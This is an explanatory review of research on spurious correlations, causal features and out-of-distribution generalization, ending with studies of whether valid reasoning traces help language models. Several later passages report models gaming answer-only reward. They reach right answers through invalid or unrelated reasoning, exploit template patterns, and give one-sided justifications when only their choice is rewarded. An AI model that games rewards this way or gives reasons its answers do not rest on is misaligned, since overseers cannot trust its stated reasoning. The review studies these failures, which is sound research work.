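Early automated edits did badly. Kaushik and colleagues tested four programs designed to reverse a text's sentiment, and human edits gave better accuracy on outside sources in all 48 comparisons. Many of the automatic edits were worse for training than ordinary data. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues had more success by allowing larger changes, which produced more natural and varied text. Their edits beat human ones in some settings, which suggests that the smallest possible changes are not always best.

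Language models can now produce edits cheaply, but quality remains a problem. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that simple automatic methods often write unnatural or contradictory text, or change the sentiment towards the wrong thing. In *Macro* (2026), edits from a language model trained for the task improved a classifier's accuracy on ordinary test data for both multilingual datasets, while edits from a weaker method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) instead tested classifiers on examples that people had edited, and found that training on model-written edits generally improved accuracy on one of its datasets, a collection of texts sorted by topic.

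A language model can also make the opposite kind of edit, changing a suspected spurious feature while keeping the correct label. This leaves every core feature as useful as before. In the example with verbs and numbers, these edits would give 90% accuracy in both columns. However, a person or program has to identify the spurious feature first.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step as well. A language model proposes surface patterns that might predict the label, and statistical tests discard those that don't. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove each remaining pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern. The procedure confirmed nine of ten suspected patterns for BERT trained on MNLI, including word overlap and negation. Balancing the training data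 across the confirmed patterns raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. In sentiment classification, the procedure found no pattern that the model relied on, and balancing the data across the suspected patterns did not help, as one would expect if the gains on HANS came from removing real shortcuts.

Edits can also replace retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit each new input to create a version with each value of the spurious feature, then average the model's predictions across the versions. Suppose a model decides whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse. The description of the work gives log-odds of 0.5 for surgeon, and the model adds 1 for a man and subtracts 1 for a woman. Its probability for surgeon is then 82% for the male version and 38% for the female version. The average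 is 60% whichever version the model is given, close to the 62% it would predict from the description alone.

This works only if the editor changes nothing except gender. Simple averaging preserves the correct ranking of examples but can give slightly wrong probabilities, so Matton and colleagues use weighted averages when their checks suggest they can estimate the weights reliably. Across two text benchmarks and six language models, the full procedure beat other methods that need no retraining and often performed nearly as well as models trained on balanced data.

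*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses both kinds of edit to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. In some pairs, the answers differ in one quality that should matter, and the reward model is trained to score the better answer higher. Other pairs are matched with an unrelated question and labeled as ties, so that the model learns not to reward features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

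### Training on many kinds of misleading image

If the variety of edits matters, training a model on many different shortcuts might teach it to avoid shortcuts it wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues tested this with SpuriVerse, their collection of misleading images, which has 124 cases. Each case has an original photograph and ten generated images with the same kind of misleading feature. They fine-tuned two open models on some of the cases and tested them on others, whose correlations were not in the training data.

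| Fine-tuning data | Llama, new cases | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, new cases | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

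The table shows accuracy on the original photographs for new cases. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions helped Llama a little and Qwen not at all, so additional training alone does not explain the large gains. Each test contained only about 25 new cases, but the improvement from generated images was far larger than the variation between runs. Fine-tuning on these images also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Increasing the share of misleading images in the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on new cases and lowered it on ordinary questions.

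Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in performance on ordinary questions to the models giving up useful shortcuts, but the models may instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer. The prominent feature suggested the wrong answer in every fine-tuning image, so a model could do well by learning this strategy. It would help on new misleading images and hurt on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right.

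The mixed training set includes ordinary questions, which makes that rule less useful. Both models kept most of their gains on new cases, and their losses on ordinary questions shrank to between 7 and 9 points. Qwen also gained 10 points from the original photographs with no loss, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Fine-tuning on matched images with and without the misleading feature would be a more decisive test. Yang and colleagues had generated such pairs to check that the features misled models, but they fine-tuned only on the misleading half.

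## Whether causal features transfer better to new domains

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could only infer which features a model relied on, because image and language models receive the whole input. With tabular data, researchers can limit a model to certain features by deleting the other columns. They can then test the argument's last step, that relying on the right features raises OOD accuracy, without having to trust an attribution method.

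These tests usually take the right features to be the causes of the outcome. Causes and core features overlap but are not the same. Doctors would consider a cough a core feature for diagnosing pneumonia, for example, but it is an effect of the disease. Results about causal features therefore apply only partly to right-for-the-right-reasons training.

### Why causes should stay reliable

Causal theory treats the world as a set of separate mechanisms, each producing one variable from its direct causes. For example, smoking raises the risk of diabetes, and having diabetes gives people an extra reason to get health insurance. Both smoking and insurance could help predict diabetes in one country's records. If the government then insured everyone, insurance would stop predicting diabetes, but smoking would still raise the risk.

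More generally, the theory expects the probability of an outcome, given all its direct causes, to be the same in every domain, where a domain is one source of data, such as a hospital or a state. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the guarantee that follows:

E_test[ℓ(Y, f_causal(X))] ≤ min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here ℓ is the loss, Y is the outcome and X is the features. Q ranges over every dataset that could result from changing the features without changing the mechanism that produces Y. The right side is the lowest worst-case loss that any model can achieve, and the causal model never does worse than that.

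The guarantee requires that the features include all the direct causes of the outcome and that the new domain differ only through changes to the features. It also concerns the worst case, in which those changes can be arbitrarily large. When the changes are mild, a model that uses other features can be much more accurate than the causal one.

### Invariant risk minimization

Often nobody knows which features are causes. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to find stable features by comparing several training domains. Ordinary training pools the domains and, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains, exploits every correlation in the pooled data. IRM instead solves

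minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f∘φ), subject to f being the best classifier for φ in every training domain e

where φ turns the input into features, f makes a prediction from them, and Rₑ is the average loss in domain e.

Suppose that a core cue is right 80% of the time in two domains, while a spurious cue is right 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. The best weight on the spurious cue is 2.94 in the first domain and 1.73 in the second, so no single classifier that uses it is best in both. A classifier that uses only the core cue has the same best weight, 1.39, in both domains. IRM therefore drops the spurious cue without anyone having to label it as spurious. But if the spurious cue were right 90% of the time in both domains, IRM would keep it, and if the core cue's reliability varied between domains, IRM might drop the core cue too.

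The standard test is ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour usually agrees with the label in two domains and usually contradicts it in a third. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares methods on a version of this test. With 500 training examples, OOD accuracy was 69% for ordinary training, 72% for IRM and 82% for a model given the digits in grey. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%. IRM closed only a quarter to a third of the gap between ordinary training and the grey-digit model, and its 3-point gain with 500 examples was about as large as the variation between runs.

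Transfer can depend heavily on the choice of training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding a domain in which colour usually contradicted the label brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to accuracy in the others, while adding another domain in which colour usually agreed with the label did not.

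Early results on less artificial images were disappointing. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each with several domains. Ordinary training performed as well as the best methods when they implemented it carefully. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since developers have no data from the new domain to tune on.

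### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt bypassed the search for causes and chose the features themselves. They collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, then used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to sort the features of each task:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
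- Arguably causal features include the causal ones, as well as any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- The full set adds everything else, including effects of the outcome.

Two of the tasks show how the sorting worked.

| | Income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts | whether a person's income is high | whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis |
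| Domains | US regions, with New England as the test | racial groups |
| Causal features | 4, such as age and place of birth | 4, such as education and former smoking |
| Arguably causal features | 15 | 17 |
| All features | 23 | 25 |

Education is only arguably a cause of income, and obesity only arguably a cause of diabetes, because the effect can also run in the other direction. People need money to attend college, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain.

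Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tuned them on in-distribution data. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy both in-distribution and OOD, allowing for error bars. Models trained on the arguably causal features also did better than those trained on the causal features in every task.

The size of the advantage varied greatly between tasks. In the income task, OOD accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 80%, including a baseline that always predicted the most common answer. In the diabetes task, it ranged only from about 82.5% to 83.5%, so even the best model gained little from any features.

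Models limited to the causal features had very little information, and in 7 of the 16 tasks they mostly predicted the more common answer. Low accuracy from such a model shows only that a few demographic facts predict poorly in any domain, not that causal features are unreliable in new ones.

Nastl and Hardt therefore also compared how far accuracy fell between the two kinds of test data. If causal features were more stable, accuracy should have fallen less for models that used only those features. In seven tasks, it fell significantly less for models that used every feature. The causal features had the advantage in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model using them predicted the more common answer. This comparison can also mislead, because when a model always gives the same answer, the change in its accuracy depends only on how common that answer is in each domain.

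Five tasks had features that were effects of the outcome. Models that used only these features were no better in-distribution than always giving the most common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly OOD. Surprisingly, adding these features to the causal features improved OOD accuracy in all five tasks.

Because some features were bound to be sorted wrongly, Nastl and Hardt also tried removing causal features one at a time, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these smaller sets beat the full set. The exceptions were in a task that predicted whether students at new schools would answer a question correctly. OOD accuracy on that task improved when the model was not given the skill the question tested, such as rounding. That feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not support the claim that causal features transfer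 better.

On the eight tasks with enough training domains to test IRM and four related methods, none of the five outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

### Whether the chosen features behaved like causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of these causal features did not behave as the theory requires. They examined the three tasks with the largest differences between causal and full feature sets. For each, they used Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of concept shift, a change between domains in how a feature relates to the outcome. Race and place of birth, two of the four causal features for income, had large concept shifts. Many features Nastl and Hardt had not considered causal had little or none.

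Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were sorted incorrectly or unrecorded variables affected the outcome. Either way, Nastl and Hardt's study tested whether the theory's assumptions hold in ordinary datasets more than whether true causes transfer well. Nastl and Hardt mostly agree, writing that their findings do not contradict the theory but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in such data.

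The concept shifts are weaker evidence of bad sorting than they seem, because the measurements score each feature separately, while the theory guarantees stability only when a model has all the causes together. Suppose people earn a high income if, and only if, they have both a degree and a full-time job. The share of graduates with a high income then equals the share who work full-time. If that share is 80% in one region and 60% in another, the relation between degrees and income differs between the regions, even though the mechanism is the same.

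Causal effects can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. They note that social scientists generally see no reason to expect causal relationships to be universal.

In *When Shift Happens*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the outcome. For example, suppose the outcome is Y = X + U, where U is unrecorded. In three domains, X averages 0, 5 and 10, while U averages 20, 10 and 0, so Y averages 20, 15 and 10. Within each domain, Y rises by 1 for each unit of X, but between domains it falls by 1. A model trained on the pooled data can learn that X lowers Y, even though X causes Y to rise.

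In a simulation of this kind, IRM and group DRO made the same error as ordinary regression. Giving the model each domain's typical values of X corrected the direction, and adding a feature informative about U improved predictions further. Such a feature can help even if it has no effect on the outcome, which would explain why non-causal features were useful in the 16 tasks.

Reddy and colleagues then reused the feature sets on eight real datasets. The table gives average OOD accuracy. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and VREx penalizes differences in loss between training domains.

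| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Almost all of XGBoost's gain came from adding the arguably causal features. Three of the five models did slightly worse when the remaining features were added. There is therefore strong evidence against using only near-certain causes, but much weaker evidence against leaving out features that have no plausible effect on the outcome. These averages come from five random choices of settings, without tuning, which may be one reason IRM and VREx did so badly.

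The real data provide weaker support for the explanation. Reddy and colleagues measured concept shift as the information that the domain gives about the outcome once the features are known. For a binary outcome, this cannot exceed one bit. Their estimates are around 2 for seven of the eight datasets, so those seven estimates cannot be accurate.

### How much a spurious cue has to change

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which

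y = ax + s·b·r + noise

where x is the causal feature and r stands for the non-causal ones. They trained linear models with s = 1. The model with all the features did better when s stayed at 1, and the model with only x did better when s changed to −1.

The point at which the advantage changes hands is easy to calculate. If the noise has variance 1, b·r has variance v, and x and r are independent with r averaging zero, the mean squared errors are

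1 + (1 − s)²v with all features, and 1 + s²v with x alone.

They are equal at s = ½, so leaving r out is better only if the relation between r and the outcome loses more than half its strength.

However, r enters this equation in the same way as x, except that the effect of r changes. The simulation therefore shows that stable features transfer better than unstable ones, which nobody disputes, but it does not show whether causes are usually the stable features.

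The earlier example, with a core cue that is right 80% of the time and a spurious cue that is right 95% of the time, has a similar threshold. The model follows the spurious cue whenever the two cues conflict, so its accuracy in a new domain equals that cue's reliability there. Dropping the spurious cue improves accuracy only if that reliability falls below 80%, the accuracy of the core cue alone. If the spurious cue's reliability drops from 95% to 85%, the model that uses it is still 5 percentage points more accurate than the one that doesn't. Judging the models by cross-entropy instead of accuracy gives almost the same threshold, 79.6%.

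The threshold also depends on how reliable the core cue is in the new domain. If that cue is right only 70% of the time there, the spurious cue has to fall below 70% before dropping it helps. This could happen with the income data, where race and place of birth had large concept shifts.

A developer who expects many new domains has to consider how often a spurious cue will reverse. Suppose the cue is 95% reliable in most domains and 5% reliable in the rest, while the causal feature is 80% reliable everywhere. If the cue reverses in one domain out of six, its average reliability is also 80%. If reversals are rarer, keeping the cue gives higher average accuracy. A hospital might still prefer to drop it, because 80% everywhere may be safer than 95% in most places and 5% in a few.

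Causal features do transfer better when a spurious correlation reverses sharply. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a colour cue that agrees with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% in the test. A model trained the ordinary way had an OOD accuracy of 14%, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%.

### Whether benchmarks contain strong enough shifts

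If most benchmarks contain only mild shifts, they will favour models that use every correlation. One sign of this is accuracy on the line, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. In the two-cue example, this pattern would appear on a benchmark where the spurious cue's reliability falls from 95% to 85%, because the shortcut model is more accurate both in-distribution and OOD.

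Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show mathematically that a test is useful only if the non-causal correlations reverse or become weak enough in the new domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, then audit leading benchmarks and find accuracy on the line in most of them. They conclude that those benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

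Ying and colleagues' artificial scenes showed the same pattern, so a mild shift is another possible reason their measures of reliance on the right regions did not help predict OOD accuracy.

If tests are limited to benchmarks where spurious features do harm, models that avoid those features will score higher almost by construction. Such benchmarks can show which methods remove a dangerous shortcut, but not how often real shortcuts are dangerous. If real shifts are usually mild, the existing benchmarks may be a fair guide to average performance, but they are a poor guide to cases where a shortcut is dangerous. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes one such case, in which a model learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. That model could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

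Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful shifts hidden in the usual benchmarks. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then ran a search for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. The table shows the largest group in which the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the group was −0.3 or lower.

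| OOD test data | All examples | Largest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the examples and −0.60 in the selected group. Searching for a negative correlation makes finding one more likely, but the team checked the groups on models not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive in random groups of examples and was only weakly positive in the examples that models most often got wrong.

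A negative correlation shows the direction of an effect but not its size. The selected group contained 77% of the X-rays, yet overall accuracy on the X-rays still rose with in-distribution accuracy, so each percentage point lost in the group must have been offset by a gain of more than three points on the other 23%. The losses were therefore probably small on average, though they may have been serious for some patients. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with enlargement in the centre of the chest or disease of the membrane around the lungs.

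Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated, so spurious features are not the only possible cause of a negative correlation.

Nastl and Hardt suggest two real tasks where causal knowledge might help. One is predicting pneumonia deaths among patients treated at home, where the asthma rule would be dangerous. The other comes from Nestor and colleagues, who trained models to predict hospital deaths from 2001 and 2002 records, then tested them on later years. Performance dropped significantly after the hospital changed its record system in 2008, but it held up surprisingly well when the team first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts defined by experts. The experts only had to identify which measurements described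 the same property of the body, not which ones caused death.

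## Correct reasoning steps and generalization in language models

Language models can write out their reasoning steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers can therefore teach a model the reasons for an answer by supplying the steps that lead to it. A model that has learned valid steps should be able to apply them to unfamiliar problems, where a model that has learned only which answers usually follow which questions may fail.

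### Rewarding answers and supervising steps

Answer-based supervision depends only on whether the final answer is right. It usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Step-based supervision also uses the reasoning. The model may learn to imitate worked solutions, or a person or program may check each step and reward the valid ones.

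Suppose a model has to calculate 3 × 4 + 2. One attempt multiplies 3 by 4 and adds 2, which gives 14. Another adds 3 and 4 and doubles the result, which also gives 14. An answer-based reward makes both methods more likely. A step-based reward favours the first, which matters on problems like 5 × 4 + 2, where the second method gives 18 instead of 22.

Training on worked solutions does not guarantee that the steps are right. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes traces that someone has checked step by step from traces that developers keep because the final answer was right. The latter can contain wrong steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment on school mathematics by Uesato and colleagues. Answer-based and step-based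 supervision led to about the same number of wrong answers, but models trained on answers alone reached more of their right answers through wrong steps.

A reasoning trace is valid if every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A valid trace can still be unfaithful, because the model's answer may not depend on it. Two studies, both of which Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati worked on, used problems whose traces a program can check. They seem to disagree about whether training on valid traces helps.

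### Unrelated traces in mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The models learned from traces that recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, with the path written after the trace as the answer. A* scores each cell it discovers as the distance from the start plus an estimate of the distance left to the goal, then explores the cell with the lowest score and repeats. A program can replay such a trace and find any illegal step.

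Some models trained on 500,000 mazes with the correct traces. Others trained on the same mazes and paths, but with each trace taken from a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a legal path to the goal. The corridor mazes also have no loops, but a different program generated them.

| Training mazes and traces | Loop-free | Corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
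| Loop-free, no traces | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they usually did at least as well as the models trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces can improve accuracy even when they don't mean what they appear to mean.

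They also report that swapped traces generalized better to new kinds of maze, but the evidence is weaker. Among the models trained on random walls, swapped traces gave a 33-percentage-point advantage on caves, but they gave the same advantage on new mazes with random walls, so the model was better at mazes in general and did not handle the shift especially well. Among the models trained on loop-free mazes, the only clear OOD advantage was on caves, where accuracy was still only 11.7%.

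In the same study, Valmeekam and colleagues got results in the opposite direction when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained open language model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces written in English.

| Fine-tuning traces | Loop-free | Corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

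They describe these results as largely consistent with the others, but correct traces beat swapped ones on every kind of maze here, by 23 points on corridors and 15 on caves. Swapped traces were little or no better than no traces. The model fine-tuned without traces did best on caves, so even correct traces did not always help.

### Arithmetic with checkable steps

Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated problems that resemble school mathematics. In one problem, the model has to find the number of organs in a salt marsh by working out how many manatees are there and how many organs each has, then multiplying the two numbers. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 21 + 18 gives 16. The program that writes each problem records which quantities depend on which, so a checker can test whether each step in a trace uses the right quantities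 and calculates correctly.

The team trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. Some models trained on swapped traces. For others, the team mixed up all the words and numbers in the first part of every trace and left the rest intact.

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
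| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so swapped traces were almost useless on the longer problems. Correct traces gave an advantage of about 40 points on problems with 23 operations. Two models trained in the same way on correct traces differed by about 10 points on those problems, so chance could easily explain the 2-point lead from lightly scrambled traces, but not the poor results from swapped traces.

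The models trained on scrambled traces learned to write a scrambled block first, so none of their traces passed the checker. A trace can evidently be useful without being valid as a whole. However, the lightest scrambling affected only about a fifth of each trace, the scrambled block still contained the right names and numbers, and the remaining steps formed a proper derivation. Together with the results for heavier scrambling and swapped traces, this shows that a model can do without some readable steps but not most of them.

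### Right answers with invalid traces

Even the model trained only on correct traces often wrote invalid ones when the problems became harder. Its traces were invalid for 0.5% of its right answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Similarly, when Valmeekam and colleagues tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training data, the share of its right answers that had valid traces fell from 88% to 52%.

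The models may still have used their traces to reach their answers, despite these figures. At 23 operations, the arithmetic model's answer was right after 94% of its valid traces but only 32% of its invalid ones. Many of the right answers after invalid traces were also due to luck. At the hardest level, 750 invalid traces led to right answers, and in 377 of them the main fault was a step that used the wrong quantities. In 234 of the 377, the step still produced the right value, typically because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In all these cases, the final answer could follow from the written steps. Such coincidences should be rarer in arithmetic with more than 23 possible values. Most of the other invalid traces were too badly formed for the checker to read.

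### Why the two studies differ

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how the problems became unfamiliar. Their harder problems need more calculations in sequence, while the new mazes have different layouts on a grid of the same size. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive calculations it can do before writing the next word. Writing down an intermediate result lets it start the next calculation from there. Consistent with this explanation, the model trained on swapped arithmetic traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but 82% of those with seven and 30% of those with eleven.

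Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove a related result for a task in which a model must follow a chain of links to its end. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always give the answer immediately. However, a single-layer transformer can solve the task by writing down each link.

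The form of the answer may matter too. A maze path is a series of steps, so a model can work through the maze while writing its answer, whereas the answer to the arithmetic problems is a single number and any written working has to come before it. Qwen3-8B reached 99.7% accuracy on loop-free mazes without traces, so a written search was unnecessary there, at least for a pretrained model.

Correct maze traces also ran to thousands of words and numbers, and models trained on them had trouble writing them. Many of the traces these models wrote reached the length limit without producing a solution, and 31% to 36% contained a formatting error, compared with 4% to 10% for models trained on swapped traces. Errors in a trace do more harm if the model has learned to base its solution on the trace, which training on unrelated traces gives it no reason to do. This could explain part of the advantage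 of swapped traces, even if valid steps are useful.

Testing how models trained on swapped traces perform on longer mazes would help to decide between these explanations. Valmeekam and colleagues ran that test only for models trained on correct traces, and accuracy fell to 16% on the longest mazes.

Neither study shows what the models computed internally. A network could calculate correctly even if its trace is invalid, and a valid trace doesn't guarantee that the network followed those steps. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to change a step partway through a trace and see whether the answer changed to match. Kambhampati and colleagues argue against reading traces as a record of a model's thoughts. Their argument is compatible with the arithmetic results, because a trace can help a model calculate without describing everything the model does.

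### When written reasons lower accuracy

If traces help mainly by making long calculations possible, they should help less on tasks that need few steps. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, on 18 tasks with and without written explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, including sentiment and topic classification, where a model can often answer directly.

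Zhu and colleagues then replaced the explanations with meaningless sequences of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the content of the explanations had caused the harm. In 100 cases where only the model trained on explanations was wrong, 75 of its explanations were illogical or off the point, 23 restated the question, and 2 had a conclusion that contradicted their reasoning. In one case, the model explained a news story about a computer company's conferences by focusing on the company's plans, and classified the story as business when the expected label was science and technology.

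GPT-3.5 wrote the training explanations, and the team kept those that led to the right answer. They inspected a sample for quality but did not check every step. Better explanations might have done less harm, although the harm persisted when stronger models wrote them. The study is evidence that explanations can be a poor way to teach a task, but it provides little evidence about robustness to distribution shift because most of the tests were in-distribution.

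### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning that rewards answers does not dictate the model's reasoning steps. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to track what the characters in a story believe. They trained seven versions on different combinations of three datasets. Accuracy on the datasets used in training rose sharply, from 27% to more than 90% in one case. On OpenToM, a collection of stories not used in training, the versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model when it reasoned step by step.

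Results on one dataset suggest what the model may have learned instead. Its questions involve one to four nested beliefs. A question with four is about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes. The table shows accuracy for each number of nested beliefs. The model was trained on questions with up to three.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
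| Original, step by step | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Trained on one to three | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Trained on four only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

The trained model did best on the questions that should be hardest. Sarangi and Salam infer that it had found a pattern in the template-generated stories that was more reliable for deeply nested questions, but they did not identify the pattern. Training also failed to carry over to a new form of question about familiar material. A model that scored 91.5% on questions about beliefs in a set of conversations scored 40.9% when it had to list the characters who knew something, slightly below the original model's 43.0%.

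These results show that answer-based reward can produce large gains that do not transfer. The study did not test whether checking the steps would have worked better.

Answer-based reward can also lead to sound steps. For the chain-following task, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that this reward trains a simple one-layer transformer to follow the links one by one, and that the learned method works on longer chains than those in training. The transformer could have received almost as much reward by moving back and forth until it reached the right end, but it learned the direct route.

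Their proof requires enough training problems that start near the end of a chain. Each problem has two chains, so a model that wanders at random reaches the right end about half the time. A right answer on a long chain therefore gives little indication of which steps were good, while a right answer on a short chain more often comes from steps in the right direction. Without enough short chains, the model learned almost nothing even after extremely long training. The task also has no spurious cue that would let the model skip the steps, whereas the stories about beliefs probably had one.

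The maze models show that a model's answers can improve without its reasoning steps improving. Valmeekam and colleagues took the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls and trained it further with rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, accuracy rose and trace validity stayed about the same.

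### Rewarding a judge's reasons

Some reward models compare two answers from a language model, list reasons and then choose the better answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared these models' reasons with those of human experts. They measured the average share of the human reasons that the model's list matched, where each of the model's reasons could match only one human reason.

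In one example, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer because the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they noted that the second omitted a required idea. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini gave none of the experts' reasons and instead cited the second answer's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters.

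Wang and colleagues trained reward models in two ways. One rewarded only the right choice. The other multiplied that reward, which is 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons:

R = R_choice × (1/H) Σₖ P(k) · m(k)

where H is the number of human reasons, m(k) is 1 if the model's *k*th reason matches one of them and 0 if it does not, and P(k) is the share of the model's first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the model matches two of them. If the matches come first in its list, the score is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If they come fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 ≈ 0.16. The model gets nothing if it makes the wrong choice.

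Rewarding only the choice reduced agreement with the human reasons from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons as well raised agreement to 0.37 and almost eliminated one-sided praise. On creative writing, which a different group of people had annotated, agreement was 0.24 before training, 0.17 after rewarding only the choice and 0.25 after rewarding both. Rewarding the reasons therefore mostly prevented a decline on creative writing and improved little on the original model.

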